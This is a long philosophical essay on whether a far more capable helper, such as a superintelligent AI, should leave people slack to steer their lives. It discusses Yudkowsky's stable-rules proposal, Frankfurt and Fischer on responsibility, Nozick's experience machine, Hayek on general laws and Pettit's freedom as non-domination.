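A harder problem is working out what would have happened if you had chosen differently. Another reader pointed out that you can't just change your decision and run events forward, because the AI's forecast came before your decision and has to change too. You have to rebuild the past to fit the imagined decision, and it isn't obvious whose idea of a sensible reconstruction to use. This reader thought a helper would have to arrange the lives people don't lead as well as the ones they do, judging what would have happened by the people's own ways of thinking.

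The first suggestion was then refined to consider whether the possible results differ in proportion to differences in what you do, which allows for degrees. Suppose a helper makes up half of any shortfall from a million. In the original case it gives you only $125, half as much as the top-up helper, and each dollar you earn below a million adds 50 cents to your final sum. With a helper that doubles your earnings, each dollar you earn adds two dollars. The reader's test doesn't determine whether doubling is better than leaving your earnings alone, but it does count against the half-shortfall helper, even though that helper gives you less than the top-up helper does.

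Help can also make results depend more on effort than they would without it. Suppose a year's work earns you $999,750 if the weather is good and nothing if there is a flood, and the two are equally likely. Working is then worth $499,875 on average. If a helper covers flood losses for people who worked but gives nothing to people who were idle, working is worth the full $999,750. Like the top-up helper, this one watches closely what you do, but its help makes your choices matter more. So the view doesn't require a helper to ignore you, although the stable rules Yudkowsky went on to propose would not adapt to individuals.

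Another reader questioned whether the top-up helper had broken the outcome's dependence on your choices. If you pursue wealth, you earn a fortune and the AI gives you a pittance. If you do nothing, the AI gives you a fortune and you live in idleness. You are choosing between two very different lives, and the outcomes count as the same only because the example ignores everything about the year except the final sum. The reader found it hard to believe that someone could be indifferent to how they had become rich and yet care so much about how the AI had chosen its gift.

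The discontented speaker can reply that you wanted to decide whether you became rich, and you didn't get to. But the reader is right that an agent can lose control of one part of an outcome and keep control of another. The daughter couldn't have lost the post at the firm she admired, but she could have arrived there knowing much less about buildings, unless her parent had also made sure she learned about them. Philosophers have also described people who seem fully responsible for a result that would have happened whatever they chose. If the philosophers are right about those cases, agency may not require the outcome to depend on your choices.

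## The view that nothing important is lost

Two independent arguments lead to this view. The first is that the daughter who wants to be an architect keeps her agency however much her parent helps, because agency lies in how she acts, not in whether things could have turned out differently. The second is that it doesn't matter whether she keeps it, because only results or experiences make a life better or worse.

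### A decision with no alternative

The first argument begins with a case by the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), he argued that you can be morally responsible for what you did even if you could not have done otherwise. Philosophers who disagreed about free will had mostly agreed that this was impossible.

Frankfurt first considered a case in which Jones decides for his own reasons to do something, and then someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. Jones would have given in to the threat, but he acts on his original reasons. Frankfurt thought Jones was as responsible as if nobody had threatened him. A critic could answer that Jones could still have defied the threat and taken the penalty, so Frankfurt changed the case to remove that option.

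In the new version, a man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not reveal this. He waits until Jones is about to decide. If he sees that Jones is going to decide against the action, he will make Jones choose it and do it, using a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of Jones's brain, whichever you think would leave Jones no choice. Black can tell in time because, say, Jones's face always twitches before one decision and never before the other. But Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing.

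Jones couldn't have done otherwise, but Frankfurt thought it would be unreasonable to excuse him or withhold praise. Without Black, Jones would have done the same thing for the same reasons, so Black's readiness to step in doesn't explain what Jones did. Frankfurt would excuse people only if they acted solely because they couldn't have done otherwise.

In the case where the parent's friend at the admired firm will step in only if needed, the daughter prepares for months and interviews well, so the friend never has to. Without the friend, her preparation, her interview and the firm's decision would all have been the same. If Jones deserves full credit for what he did, she seems to deserve it too.

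But Black would have changed Jones's decision, whereas the friend would have changed only the result of the daughter's decisions. A case John Locke described in the seventeenth century is closer to hers. A man is carried into a room while asleep and locked in. He wakes to find a person he has longed to see, and he gladly stays. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) separates his decision to stay from his staying. He can be responsible for the decision, but he could have decided differently and tried to get out. It is much less clear that he is responsible for still being in the room. The daughter could also have decided to be idle, so everyone can agree that she is responsible for working. To credit her with getting the job, we need an account of responsibility for consequences.

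### Guiding without choosing between outcomes

The philosopher John Martin Fischer developed such an account. In *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions* (1997), he imagines steering a car to the right. In the ordinary case, he could have steered it left. In a second case, the steering has a hidden fault, and the car would have gone right even if he had turned the wheel left. He never tries to turn left, so the fault has no effect and he steers exactly as in the first case. Fischer says that he has *guidance control* in both cases, since he guides the car to the right. He also has *regulative control*, the power to make the car go somewhere else, but only in the first case.

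To have guidance control of an action, you must act through a process that is your own and that responds to reasons. Fischer tests for responsiveness by asking whether the same kind of process would have led you to act differently in at least some situation where you had good reason to. You must also recognise reasons in a reasonably coherent way. Jones passes because his ordinary deliberation, without interference from Black, could have led him to a different decision.

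The second condition for guidance control of a consequence is that the consequence must be sensitive to what you do. In testing for this, Fischer ignores any event that didn't actually happen but would have started another route to the same consequence. The friend's intervention is such an event, and without it the daughter wouldn't have got the job if she had interviewed badly. So on Fischer's account she had guidance control over getting the job, even though she could not have failed to get it.

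### When the helper acts

Frankfurt could ignore Black because Black never intervened, but most helpers do. The parent hired tutors before the daughter's exams and would have hired twice as many if she had worked half as hard. Fischer's test includes the tutors she had as part of her circumstances and leaves out the extra ones, who were never hired. She would have done worse with the same tutors and less work, so she guided her exam results.

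The test gives a different answer if the friend signed the daughter's contract before the interview. The signing actually happened, and it guarantees her the job however badly she interviews, so she didn't guide that result. Fischer similarly separates trying from succeeding when he discusses failures to act. In his example, John sees a child struggling in the sea and can't be bothered to help. Unknown to him, the child is about to drown and nobody could reach it in time. Fischer holds John responsible for not trying to save the child, but not for failing to save it. By the same reasoning, the daughter whose contract was already signed deserves credit for her effort but not for the job.

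The case is harder when the AI gives you $250 because it forecasts that you will fall that much short of a million. By Fischer's test, the contented speaker is right that you guided yourself to the million, because the $250 gift actually happened and the larger gift you would have received for idling did not. But Frankfurt's reason for ignoring Black doesn't fully apply. Black's plan had no effect on what happened, whereas the AI gave you exactly $250 because it planned to make up any shortfall. The plan therefore helps explain your final sum, though not why you worked. Frankfurt's case supports giving you full credit for your work, but it doesn't settle how much you deserve for the final sum.

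The case does not support a helper who changes the person's mind. If the parent had used hypnosis to make the daughter want to be an architect, the daughter would be in the same position as Jones after Black intervened. Fischer requires the process behind an action to be the agent's own, but in the 1997 paper he relies on an intuitive understanding of what that means. It is not obvious how this applies to subtler influence, such as a helper spending years arranging a child's surroundings so that she comes to want what it can provide.

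### What acting is worth

Even if the daughter guided herself into the job, you might ask why guidance should matter when it made no difference to the result. Fischer (1999), in *Responsibility and Self-Expression*, answers by comparing guidance to making art. A sculptor makes a sculpture, driven by his own creativity. If he hadn't, a friend who knew about the idea would have made one identical down to the last molecule. The world would have contained the same kind of sculpture either way, but his making it still has value. Fischer thinks this is because the sculptor expressed himself, and that people who act responsibly also express themselves, by writing part of the story of their lives.

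He takes the idea of a life story from the philosopher David Velleman, who argued that the value of an event depends partly on how it relates to the rest of a life. Suppose you spend ten unhappy years in a marriage and then ten happy ones. If the hard years helped the marriage mature, they may harm your life less than if you had divorced and found happiness with someone else, even if you were equally happy at each moment in both cases.

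This argument supports some kinds of help better than others. If the friend only waited in reserve, the daughter's months of preparation can be the foundation of her career. If the friend had already signed the contract, her preparation came before the job but didn't lead to it, so it has a different place in her story. Fischer also recognises that self-expression isn't enough for responsibility. Someone acting under manipulation might still be writing a life story, but wouldn't be responsible for what they did.

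Fischer discusses an example that the philosopher Keith Wyma gives from his own childhood. When Wyma first rode a bicycle without training wheels, at age four, his father ran alongside with his hands resting lightly on the boy, ready to tighten his grip. Wyma rode straight ahead, but afterwards he wondered whether the triumph was really his. As an adult he concluded that it was, because he could have wobbled enough to need steadying but didn't. Fischer agrees that the triumph was Wyma's, but he thinks this is because of how Wyma pedalled and kept his balance, and that the possibility of wobbling is irrelevant.

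### Responsible for the act but not steering

The main reply to the first argument is that the daughter may be responsible for everything she did and still not have steered her future. Frankfurt himself says of Jones, "What action he performs is not up to him." Fischer likewise accepts that Jones doesn't select one path for the world from several open to him. Both were asking when people deserve praise or blame, and the discontented speaker can accept their answer, because the complaint was about who settled the outcome.

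The philosopher Peter van Inwagen made a related distinction between responsibility for an act and responsibility for a fact. *Responsibility and Control* (Fischer, 1982) illustrates it with an election. Black has put a device in Jones's brain that will make him vote for Reagan if he shows signs of choosing Carter. Jones votes for Reagan without any interference. Van Inwagen holds that Jones is responsible for his particular act of voting, which he could have avoided, because a vote that the device produced would have been a different act with different causes. But he holds that Jones is not responsible for the *fact* that he votes for Reagan. If Jones were, he would also be responsible for the fact that either he votes for Reagan on his own or the device makes him do it. Van Inwagen asks why Jones would not then also be responsible for the fact that either he votes for Reagan on his own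 or two plus two is four.

Fischer had two objections. First, he doubted that a different cause always makes a different event. For example, the attack on Pearl Harbor would arguably have been the same attack if the Emperor had ordered it in different words. Second, he pointed out that if the device had taken over, Jones's vote would not have come from his own reasoning, so although something different would have happened, Jones could not have *deliberately* done anything different.

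The second objection is weaker in the daughter's case. She could have decided to stop working, and nobody would have interfered. But she couldn't have changed where she ended up working. It is therefore natural to credit her with her work but not with having a post at the firm, whatever we decide about Jones.

She may still have settled something else. Frankfurt grants that it is in a way up to Jones whether he acts on his own or because Black intervenes. With a friend in reserve, it is similarly up to the daughter whether she earns the job or receives it as a favour. Fischer thinks this kind of alternative is too slight to make Jones responsible, since Jones knows nothing about Black and isn't choosing whether to act on his own. The same is true of the daughter unless she knows about the friend, in which case she can deliberately choose to earn the job. So an open offer of rescue would leave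 her more to decide than a secret one, although it might tempt her to work less.

Some philosophers reject Frankfurt's cases altogether, including some who think responsibility is compatible with determinism. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* defends that compatibility, but argues that anyone who starts out thinking responsibility requires alternatives should still think so after hearing about Jones and Black.

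### Whether only results or experiences count

The second argument doesn't depend on any of this. Nobody with cancer would want a researcher to turn down a cure so that she could discover it herself. Even the discontented speaker in *Free to Optimize* accepts this, and objects only when the goal is to steer your own life. A defender of the second argument can ask why steering your own life should be different, and what the daughter gains by insisting on it if she would be happier and design better buildings with more help.

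One version of the argument holds that only experiences matter. It therefore rejects Yudkowsky's answer to Toby Ord, that the same brain state can contain more fun if the person you love is real than if they are an unconscious puppet. Yudkowsky added that a theory of value based on the neurology of happiness would imply that we should stimulate the brain's pleasure centres directly. Ord replied that Yudkowsky's view sounded like a theory of the good life, and that "fun" was a strange name for it, since someone could be having fun and still be in a condition the theory counted as bad. Ord was questioning Yudkowsky's choice of words and didn't claim that only experiences matter.

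Another commenter objected that if you knew your lover was a puppet, your brain state would be different. Someone replied by asking what would follow if you didn't know, and said they wouldn't choose to have the knowledge erased and call that a success. The first commenter suggested separating success from fun. You can fail to get things you want without having less fun, if those things would never affect your experience. Someone who thinks only experiences matter can therefore accept that people want to steer their lives, but deny that their lives go worse if they only seem to be steering them.

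Another version of this view counts only results, not experiences. One commenter thought that what matters is the state reality ends up in, and that devoting a billion galaxies to fun would waste them as surely as devoting them to pain. On this view, strong help loses nothing only if a "result" excludes how it came about. If "the daughter became an architect through her own work" can be a result, someone who counts only results can still object to the parent. The argument therefore needs a reason to exclude such facts. The cancer example provides one only for problems where nobody cares who solves them.

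### Nozick's machines

Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), tests the first version. The machine can give you any experience you choose, such as that of writing a great poem, while your brain is connected to a device. Nozick thought we would, and should, refuse to live in it. As Kraut (2024) explains it, we would be passive consumers of experience inside the machine, and it is better to live our own lives, which no machine can do for us. Nozick also thought there was no answer to what kind of person someone would be after years in the machine. He calls plugging in "a kind of suicide" (quoted in Florida International University's *Lecture Supplement on Robert Nozick's "The Experience Machine"*).

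But the daughter has a real job and designs real buildings, so you can refuse the experience machine and still think she has lost nothing. Nozick also imagined two lesser-known machines. The transformation machine turns you into whatever sort of person you would like to be. The result machine, described in *The Experience Machine*, produces in the world any result you would have produced and adds your share to anything you would have done with other people. If you used all three, you would have the experiences and character you wanted, and the world would contain everything you would have achieved. If you would still refuse to use them, you must care about something besides experiences, character and results.

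This is a serious problem for the second argument, but it doesn't show that the discontented speaker is right. The result machine does the work for you, though its results still depend on you because it produces what *you* would have produced. With the top-up helper, you still do the work, but the total doesn't depend on it. Someone who refuses the result machine because they want to do things themselves therefore has a reason to prefer the helper, and might be quite satisfied with Fischer's guidance control.

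How bad the result machine seems also depends on how it works. According to the University of Notre Dame's *The Experience Machine*, it produces the results of the actions you experience yourself doing. If you choose those actions as you go along, the machine is rather like a robot that a surgeon operates from another room, and many people would say the surgeon performed the operation. If you choose a programme of experiences before plugging in, you make one real decision and the machine does the rest.

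Refusing to enter an experience machine may also reveal little about what makes life good. Philosophy Break's *Does Nozick’s Experience Machine Refute Hedonism?* points out that people may be uneasy about the technology, or may have a *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for things as they are. You can test for the bias by reversing the question. Suppose a credible source tells you that you are in an experience machine now, and you can either leave for a reality you know nothing about or forget the conversation and stay. In a 2022 essay, the philosopher Lorenzo Buscicchi reported that most people in empirical studies chose to stay. If people cared most about contact with reality, they should have chosen to leave.

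This weakens the usual case against the experience machine, because some people who refuse it may only want to keep the life they have. But it doesn't show that only experiences matter. Leaving the machine means giving up everyone you know for a world that could be much worse, so people might stay even if they value reality highly. The reversed question is also about the experience machine, not the result machine. To apply the same test to strong help, you could tell people that a helper had been securing their successes all along, and ask whether they wanted it to stop. If most people wanted to keep their helper and most people without one refused it, attachment to the status quo would explain both answers better than the value of steering would.

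### What each argument would have to prove

The first argument succeeds only if guidance is all that is worth having in agency, and not just all that praise and blame require. Fischer's comparison with the sculptor is meant to show this, but he acknowledges that reasonable people can disagree with him about whether responsibility requires making a difference. Someone who wants to decide whether she becomes an architect also wants more than to express herself on the way there. The argument also requires that the stronger agent leave the weaker one's guidance intact, which is plausible for a parent who stands ready to intervene, but false for one who has the contract signed before the interview.

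Defenders of the second argument have to explain why people would be wrong to refuse the result machine. Defenders who think only experiences count must also persuade people to accept the experience machine, and status quo bias would have to account for nearly all of the reluctance to do so. Those who think only results count must explain why it doesn't matter who produced them, even for personal goals that people want to achieve themselves.

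Even if the second argument succeeds, it doesn't give the parent a reason to decide everything. If the daughter can use some slack well, leaving it to her makes the results no worse, so someone who cares only about results could be indifferent between leaving her that choice and making it for her. If she values making the choice herself even slightly, the parent should leave it to her.

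## The view that the stronger agent should leave slack through stable rules

A parent who wants their daughter to decide part of her own career has to leave some of the outcome open. Human parents do this whether they mean to or not, but a far more capable helper would have to do it on purpose. Yudkowsky proposed that such a helper improve the rules people live under and then leave people alone.

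### Slack from incapacity and slack from restraint

In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky points out that a human helper is unlikely to have used every link you can understand between your actions and their results. A parent can hire tutors and call a friend for a daughter, but doesn't know which colleague she will learn most from and can't shape her character in fine detail. She can use the slack left by what the parent misses. Being raised by parents is our closest experience of being looked after by a more capable mind, but Yudkowsky doesn't think it is very close, because parents are only human.

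A much stronger helper could use all those links. Wherever a choice of yours would improve your life, the helper could make that improvement before you did. Any choices you still had would be ones the helper had decided to leave to you.

The family with 1,024 possible careers illustrates the difference. One parent narrows them down to the best 64 and can do no better. Another could pick the very best career but stops at the best 64. Either way, the daughter has 6 bits of slack. If both parents improve enough to narrow the range 16 times further, the first narrows the careers down to the best 4, leaving that daughter 2 bits of slack. The second still stops at 64, so that daughter keeps her 6 bits.

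Slack that exists because the helper is unable to remove it doesn't depend on goodwill, but it shrinks as the helper becomes more capable. If the helper instead leaves slack by choosing to hold back, that slack can survive any increase in the helper's ability, but it lasts only as long as the helper keeps holding back. Some philosophers deny that slack of this second kind makes anyone free.

When slack comes from restraint, the helper also chooses where to leave it. A parent who can't predict how a child's interviews will go leaves the outcome open, even if it is the last thing the parent would want to leave to chance. A helper who is holding back can let you choose your curtains while deciding your career for you.

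An AI that could decide your career but doesn't leaves it open, however much cleverer it is, provided it also holds back when you are about to choose badly. One commenter on *Free to Optimize* asked whether a friendly AI would have to simplify the world until people were better optimisers than it was, since otherwise it would still determine what happened. That would follow if an AI could leave people slack only by being unable to interfere.

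### Other meanings of slack

In engineering and mathematics, slack is the gap between a limit and how much of it you are using. If your budget is $100 and you spend $80, you have $20 of slack. In project planning, a task's slack is how long you can delay it without delaying the whole project. When the slack reaches zero, the constraint *binds*, which means it stops you from doing something you might otherwise do.

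The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave the word a broader sense in 2017, defining slack as the absence of binding constraints on behaviour. A later post, *another look at slack*, defends this definition by distinguishing being under a constraint from being affected by it. A law against sleeping under bridges applies to everyone, but it doesn't affect rich people, who would sleep at home anyway. You can stop a constraint from binding by removing it, by building up resources that protect you from it, such as a house in this case, or by finding a way round it. Slack resembles freedom, but it also concerns natural constraints and ones you took on yourself, whereas arguments about freedom are mostly about constraints that other people impose.

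The post also explains why the number of constraints is a poor guide to how much slack someone has. A person with very few constraints can have little slack if one of them is tight enough to hold back everything else. Removing a constraint can even reduce slack, if people then have to compete by giving up what they had in reserve. For example, if a town lets its shops open on Sundays, shopkeepers who valued their day off may find they can't afford to take it.

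These senses concern the room between you and your limits, whereas slack in Yudkowsky's sense concerns what another agent has left for you to settle. You can have plenty of one kind and none of the other. The helper who tops up your earnings to a million dollars gives you an enormous margin for error, which is slack by Mowshowitz's definition. But as long as you earn less than a million, your decisions don't change how much you end up with, so the helper has left you nothing to settle. A poor farmer with no helper is in the opposite position, because her harvest depends heavily on her decisions and a single bad one could ruin her.

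People who recommend "slack" may be recommending opposite things. The word can mean spare resources, which make your mistakes matter less, or the room a helper leaves you to act, which makes them matter more.

### Slack and exploration

Scott Alexander, another blogger, argued in *Studies On Slack* (2020) that slack can also lead to better results. He imagines a planet of eyeless animals on which an eye has three parts, which have to evolve in order. Each part requires the animal to eat 1% more food, and none helps until all three are present. (On Earth, he notes, biologists believe that each step was useful by itself.) If the fittest animal always survives and the least fit always dies, any animal with only the first part dies, and eyes never evolve. If competition is weaker and luck matters more, some animals with one useless part survive long enough to have descendants with all three.

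Slack here means relief from competition, and Alexander doesn't think more of it is always better. Without competition, a few animals might evolve eyes by chance, but the eyes wouldn't spread. He sees the same pattern in industry. As he understands the history, Japanese tariffs after the Second World War gave Toyota time to develop its own methods before American carmakers could drive it out of business, and American tariffs were low enough for its improved cars to later win American customers. Monopolies can afford research that takes decades to pay off, and Xerox's laboratory invented the graphical interface and the laser printer. But monopolies can also stagnate, and Xerox wasn't the first company to bring the personal computer to market.

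Few of these examples are strong evidence. The animals are imaginary, and Alexander describes some of his history as ungrounded amateur speculation. Without a way to measure slack, it is also easy to decide after the fact that any success had the right amount. A reader of the post pointed out that slack helps research only if the researchers want to do research. A scientist who couldn't be sacked and didn't care about science might spend the time on video games.

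The argument applies to the daughter. A parent who made sure that every year of her career went better than the last would keep her out of a job that went badly for three years and then led to something wonderful. But that mistake comes from limited foresight. A helper who could foresee the wonderful outcome from the start could guide her through the three bad years or spare her them. Exploration is most useful when nobody knows where the best outcomes are, so the need for it gives a superintelligence less reason to leave slack than it gives a parent.

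Alexander's account of where slack comes from is more useful for Yudkowsky's proposal. No animal can decide to compete less hard, because it would lose to those that didn't. A researcher whose job is up for review every year can't risk a project that will show nothing for five years. A rule that covers all the researchers at a university, such as tenure, can give them slack that none could have secured alone.

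### Managed and unmanaged agents

A newer argument holds that close management makes agents weaker. It starts with processes inside a single mind. Suppose you want caffeine, and part of your mind starts trying to get coffee. If the coffee machine is broken and you decide to have tea, you don't want that part to keep pushing you to go to a café. A mind therefore has to limit the processes it starts, by keeping some possibilities out of their reach and shutting them down when they get in the way.

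On this view, these fences block far more thinking than intended. To prevent one unwanted action, the manager has to rule out many lines of thought that might have led to it and many more that wouldn't have. The managed agent's reasoning then fails unpredictably, and it never develops the more complex skills that depend on reliable simpler ones. The recommended alternative is to choose agents that already value honesty and cooperation, and then trust them.

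There is very little evidence for this. Its proponent reports having noticed that closely managed agents are weaker in many ways, but offers no experiment, measurement or definition of weakness that would let anyone else check. Even if the pattern is real, poor performance could be the cause of close management, because managers watch people more closely when they are doing badly. The argument is also about managers who want to stop an agent from pursuing the wrong goal, whereas the parent and daughter have the same goal. Experiments on automation and control provide better evidence about how help affects people's skills.

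### The proposal

Yudkowsky doesn't list the improvements the stronger agent should make to the world's rules. One commenter on *Free to Optimize* proposed plugging "the most important holes", such as accidental death, illness and asteroids, and leaving people to enjoy themselves.

After improving the rules, the agent keeps them stable, so that what you learn this year about the effects of your actions is still true next year. It also keeps them simple enough for people to understand, so that you can plan around them. It doesn't adjust them to individuals, because it could then cancel out your efforts, as the top-up helper does.

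Another commenter compared this with government help. He would much rather have fixed rules, such as a set weekly payment, for a set number of weeks, to anyone unemployed, than an official who decided how much he deserved or whether the money would make him lazy. Someone else suggested an unconditional income for everybody, with any earnings on top.

An unconditional income leaves more up to the person receiving it than some other fixed rules would. Suppose the law topped up every income below a million dollars a year to a million. This rule would be stable, easy to understand and the same for everyone, but your earnings below a million would make no more difference than they do with the top-up helper. So the rules also have to let results vary with what people do. Yudkowsky seems to intend this, since he wants rules that people can use to optimise their own futures. Even the guaranteed million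 would be better than a secret helper in one respect, because you would know about it and could decide whether to aim higher.

He thinks that, unless he has missed a flaw, the proposal sets a minimum standard for any other solution. He calls it the least poisonous form of help he has been able to think of, and adds that he is only human.

### Precedent, gravity and gods

Yudkowsky's model for this is the legal principle of *stare decisis*, which binds courts to follow earlier decisions. At first he thought it was foolish, because later judges know more than earlier ones and no engineer would accept an old design as binding. He changed his mind when he learned the usual justification, which is that people need to know the legal consequences before they sign a contract or decide how to behave. A judge who considered every question afresh might decide some cases better, but nobody could plan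 around the results. On this view, a judge's job is to maintain predictable conditions in which other people can improve their own lives, rather than to make the world as good as possible.

One commenter gave a second reason for precedent, which is that judges who know their decision will bind future judges have an incentive to look for a good rule rather than just favour the party they like. If a kind person drives carelessly into a loathsome one who was driving well, the kind person should pay, and a judge who is thinking about all future collisions is more likely to say so. A well-meaning superintelligence would be similarly tempted to favour whoever was suffering in front of it. If it had to treat everyone in the same position the same way, it would have to consider the effects on all of them.

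The other model is gravity. Yudkowsky says that people pray to gods even when there are none, so they would certainly pray to something that resembled one. But nobody prays to gravity to ignore their aeroplane. People know how gravity works and that it doesn't adapt to anyone's needs, so they learn to build aeroplanes. If a superintelligence could be persuaded to make exceptions, learning to persuade it would often be more worthwhile than learning to fly.

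### Hayek's argument for general laws

As one commenter noted, the economist Friedrich Hayek had made much the same case for predictable law decades earlier, in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944). He describes the rule of law as government by rules fixed and announced in advance, so that people can foresee how the state will use its powers and plan accordingly. He compares such rules to signposts, and contrasts them with orders about which road to take. He says the rules should be intended to last so long that nobody can tell which particular people they will help.

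The state still acts under such rules. It may enforce honest weights and measures, for example, but traders can foresee what it will do and take that into account. Often the content of a rule matters less than whether everybody keeps to it. It makes little difference whether a country drives on the left or the right, as long as all its drivers do the same.

According to *Hayek and the Rule of Law*, Hayek's later work described the law as a source of facts that people can count on, which lets them predict more of the results of their own actions. This works only if people know the rules beforehand and new laws apply only to the future. A driver can then rely on everyone else keeping left, much as a pilot relies on gravity.

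Hayek's economic argument is that only the person on the spot fully understands their own circumstances, so they should make the decisions that depend on those circumstances. To decide well, they have to be able to predict what the state will do. But nobody can predict the state's actions if it adapts them to the circumstances of the moment. Hayek concludes that individuals find it harder to plan as the state plans more.

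The first step of the argument would be weaker if the helper were a superintelligence, since it might understand the daughter's circumstances better than she does. The rest would still apply, because she can only plan around what she can predict. If the helper keeps responding to facts she doesn't have, it will look erratic to her even if everything it does is wise.

### Whether people could understand the rules

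A commenter on *Free to Optimize* doubted that improved rules could be anything like gravity, because the improvements people want concern complicated things, such as injury and fairness, that have no simple description in physics. Applying such rules might take intelligence, and if that intelligence were deliberately made unlike a person, people would live under an alien mind, though a fairly friendly one. The commenter thought people might find it easier to live with something that at least seemed like a person, because human brains are good at understanding people.

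Yudkowsky replied that the relevant simplicity is simplicity for humans. Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism have a much shorter complete description than a judge's reasoning does, but most of us find the judge easier to predict because we can think through the case in a similar way. He added that a world with meddling gods cleverer than humans would be less predictable even by this standard. His proposal allows the mind that produces the rules to be completely alien, as long as the rules make sense to people. An AI that understood people well enough to improve their world could presumably tell which rules they would understand.

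This reply limits what the AI can do, since it has to give up any rule that would work well but that nobody could follow. Human law suggests that the limit would be tight. Yudkowsky conceded that modern legal systems fail his test, because nobody can know all the regulations. In the comments he proposed a constitutional limit on the total length of the law, so that one person could read all of it in a month while sleeping eight hours a night.

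The discussion that followed shows why such a limit is hard to keep. One commenter claimed that a good tax code would fit on about a page, with a list of rates and a few deductions. Others replied that one popular American tax credit alone takes several pages, and that the single page would not define income. If the statute leaves such questions out, the courts have to answer them, and their answers are law too. One reader concluded that a law cannot be both unambiguous and easy for an ordinary person to understand.

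Some of the length has other causes. Commenters blamed legislators who hide favours for their supporters, and the difficulty of repealing a rule once people are used to it. A well-meaning AI that made all the rules itself could avoid both problems, but it would still have to define what counts as income.

### Whether choosing the rules settles the outcome

Another commenter wanted "fundamental choices, not choices within a scheme" that the AI had devised. People have always chosen within a scheme they didn't pick, including the laws of physics and the century they were born in, but nobody designed those with particular people in mind. A superintelligence might be able to foresee what each of us would do under any rules it considered.

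Hayek's moral argument for general laws makes this difficulty worse. He holds that if a state could foresee exactly how each policy would affect particular people, almost any policy it picked would mean choosing between their aims. To be impartial, it must have no answer to certain questions, the kind we would settle by tossing a coin. Hayek was arguing against economic planning by governments with nothing like that foresight. But if he is right, general rules protect people partly because the rule-maker can't foresee how the rules will affect particular people, and a superintelligence might be able to.

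Suppose the admired firm has one vacancy and two candidates. The daughter does better than her rival in interviews but worse in written tests. If her parent knows this and can set the firm's hiring rules, the parent can give her the job by requiring every candidate to be interviewed. The rule is general, public and easy to understand. The daughter would still lose if she didn't prepare, but the parent has chosen the winner.

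This works because there are only two candidates. A rough calculation shows that when many people live under the same few rules, there aren't enough possible rules to fix everyone's result. Suppose an AI wanted to be able to put each of eight billion people into any of 16 careers solely by choosing the rules. It would need a different rule book for every possible assignment of careers, which takes 4 bits per person, or 32 billion bits of text. A person reading 250 words a minute for sixteen hours a day could read about 7 million words in Yudkowsky's month. At a generous 48 bits a word, that is less than 350 million bits, or about a hundredth of what the AI would need.

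Short rules therefore leave slack even if the rule-maker can foresee everything, provided it acts only through the rules. The AI couldn't use them to decide every person's career, but it could still write them to favour a minority or to move everyone in the same direction, for example by making architecture extremely well paid.

The AI could reduce that danger by choosing the rules from general facts about people, without working out how they would affect anyone in particular. It would then have, by choice, the ignorance that Hayek relied on. Outsiders would find this very hard to check, since an AI that did work out the effects could choose the same rules. The value of the rules would also depend on how the AI reasoned, which the contented speaker in the million-dollar case found a strange thing to care about.

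### Harm that the helper could have prevented

Fixed rules sometimes give bad results that the rule-maker could have avoided by making an exception. Hayek accepts this because he thinks people can rely on a rule only if it applies in every case, even where we feel it to be unjust. But a commenter on *Free to Optimize* wrote that the designers of the legal system had to choose between a consistent system that endlessly repeated its mistakes and an inconsistent one that corrected them. They chose consistency, so he thought it absurd to call the result a justice system.

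Hayek's defence again depends on ignorance. In a passage quoted by Econlib, he says we must keep to the rules that have served best on the whole because we don't know where following them will lead in a particular instance. A footnote there cites the economist Abba Lerner, who defended free trade as a general rule but granted that someone who knew all the circumstances and effects would sometimes do better not to apply it. People rarely know that much, so they are usually wise to follow the rule, but a superintelligence might often know enough to see when it should make an exception. If it let someone die because rescuing them would break the pattern, it couldn't excuse itself by saying it hadn't foreseen the death.

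One reply is to make rescue one of the rules. "Anyone who is about to drown will be pulled out" is as general as a speed limit, and people can plan around it. Such a rule removes very little slack if it excludes only the worst outcomes. In the example with 1,024 careers, ruling out the worst 64 leaves 960, which reduces the slack from 10 bits to about 9.9. Guaranteeing one of the *best* 64 would reduce it to 6. A helper can prevent disasters and still leave people nearly all their other options, although a reliable rescue may make them careless.

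General rules could also provide relief from hardship short of disaster. One commenter worried that people might despair if life under the rules was too painful, and wanted to be able to leave now and then to rest somewhere easier. The rules could offer that to everyone on the same terms. But each provision like this makes the rules longer, and some harms are too specific for any short rule to cover. A helper that wanted to prevent all of those harms would have to go back to dealing with people one at a time.

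The rule-maker can also correct its mistakes by announcing better rules that apply from a future date. This answers the complaint that a consistent system must repeat its errors for ever, though it doesn't help people harmed before the change. It also means the rules are stable only because the stronger agent chooses not to change them more often. An agent that can rewrite the rules for everyone next year could presumably also rewrite them tomorrow to target one person, which nobody could do with gravity.

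## The view that slack left at another's pleasure is not freedom

Suppose the daughter who wants to be an architect has 16 good careers that her parent would let her take, which gives her 4 bits of slack. Her parent has never wanted to have any of her offers withdrawn, but could do it by ringing a friend. The philosopher Philip Pettit would say that the daughter is not free in choosing her career, because she can choose it only with her parent's permission.

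### The kindly master

Pettit belongs to the republican tradition in political philosophy, which defines freedom by contrast with slavery. Its standard example is a slave whose kind master lets him do whatever he wants. Simpson (2017) explains in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that whether this slave is free depends on which of two conceptions of freedom we use. On the liberal conception, freedom as *non-interference*, you are free in a choice if nobody restricts it or is likely to, so the slave is free if his master's kindness is reliable. On Pettit's conception, freedom as *non-domination*, you are free in a choice only if nobody has the power to interfere in it except in ways you control. The slave is unfree on this conception because his master could start giving him orders at any time.

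Pettit also compares freedom to a row of open doors, and requires that there be "no doorkeeper who can close a door" with little difficulty or penalty (quoted in *Digital Domination*, 2025). In *Preserving Republican Freedom* (2019), Lovett and Pettit apply the idea to marriage in nineteenth-century Britain and America, where husbands had wide power over their wives. A wife with a kind husband was better off than one with a cruel husband, but she could do as she liked only as long as he stayed kind.

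A power to interfere amounts to domination only if it is *arbitrary*. The philosopher Sparrow explains this condition in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), using Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997). Power is arbitrary if its holders can use it as they please and nothing forces them to follow the interests of those affected, as those people themselves judge them. A parent who can block a daughter's career for her own good, regardless of what she thinks is good for her, has arbitrary power over her, even if the parent is always right.

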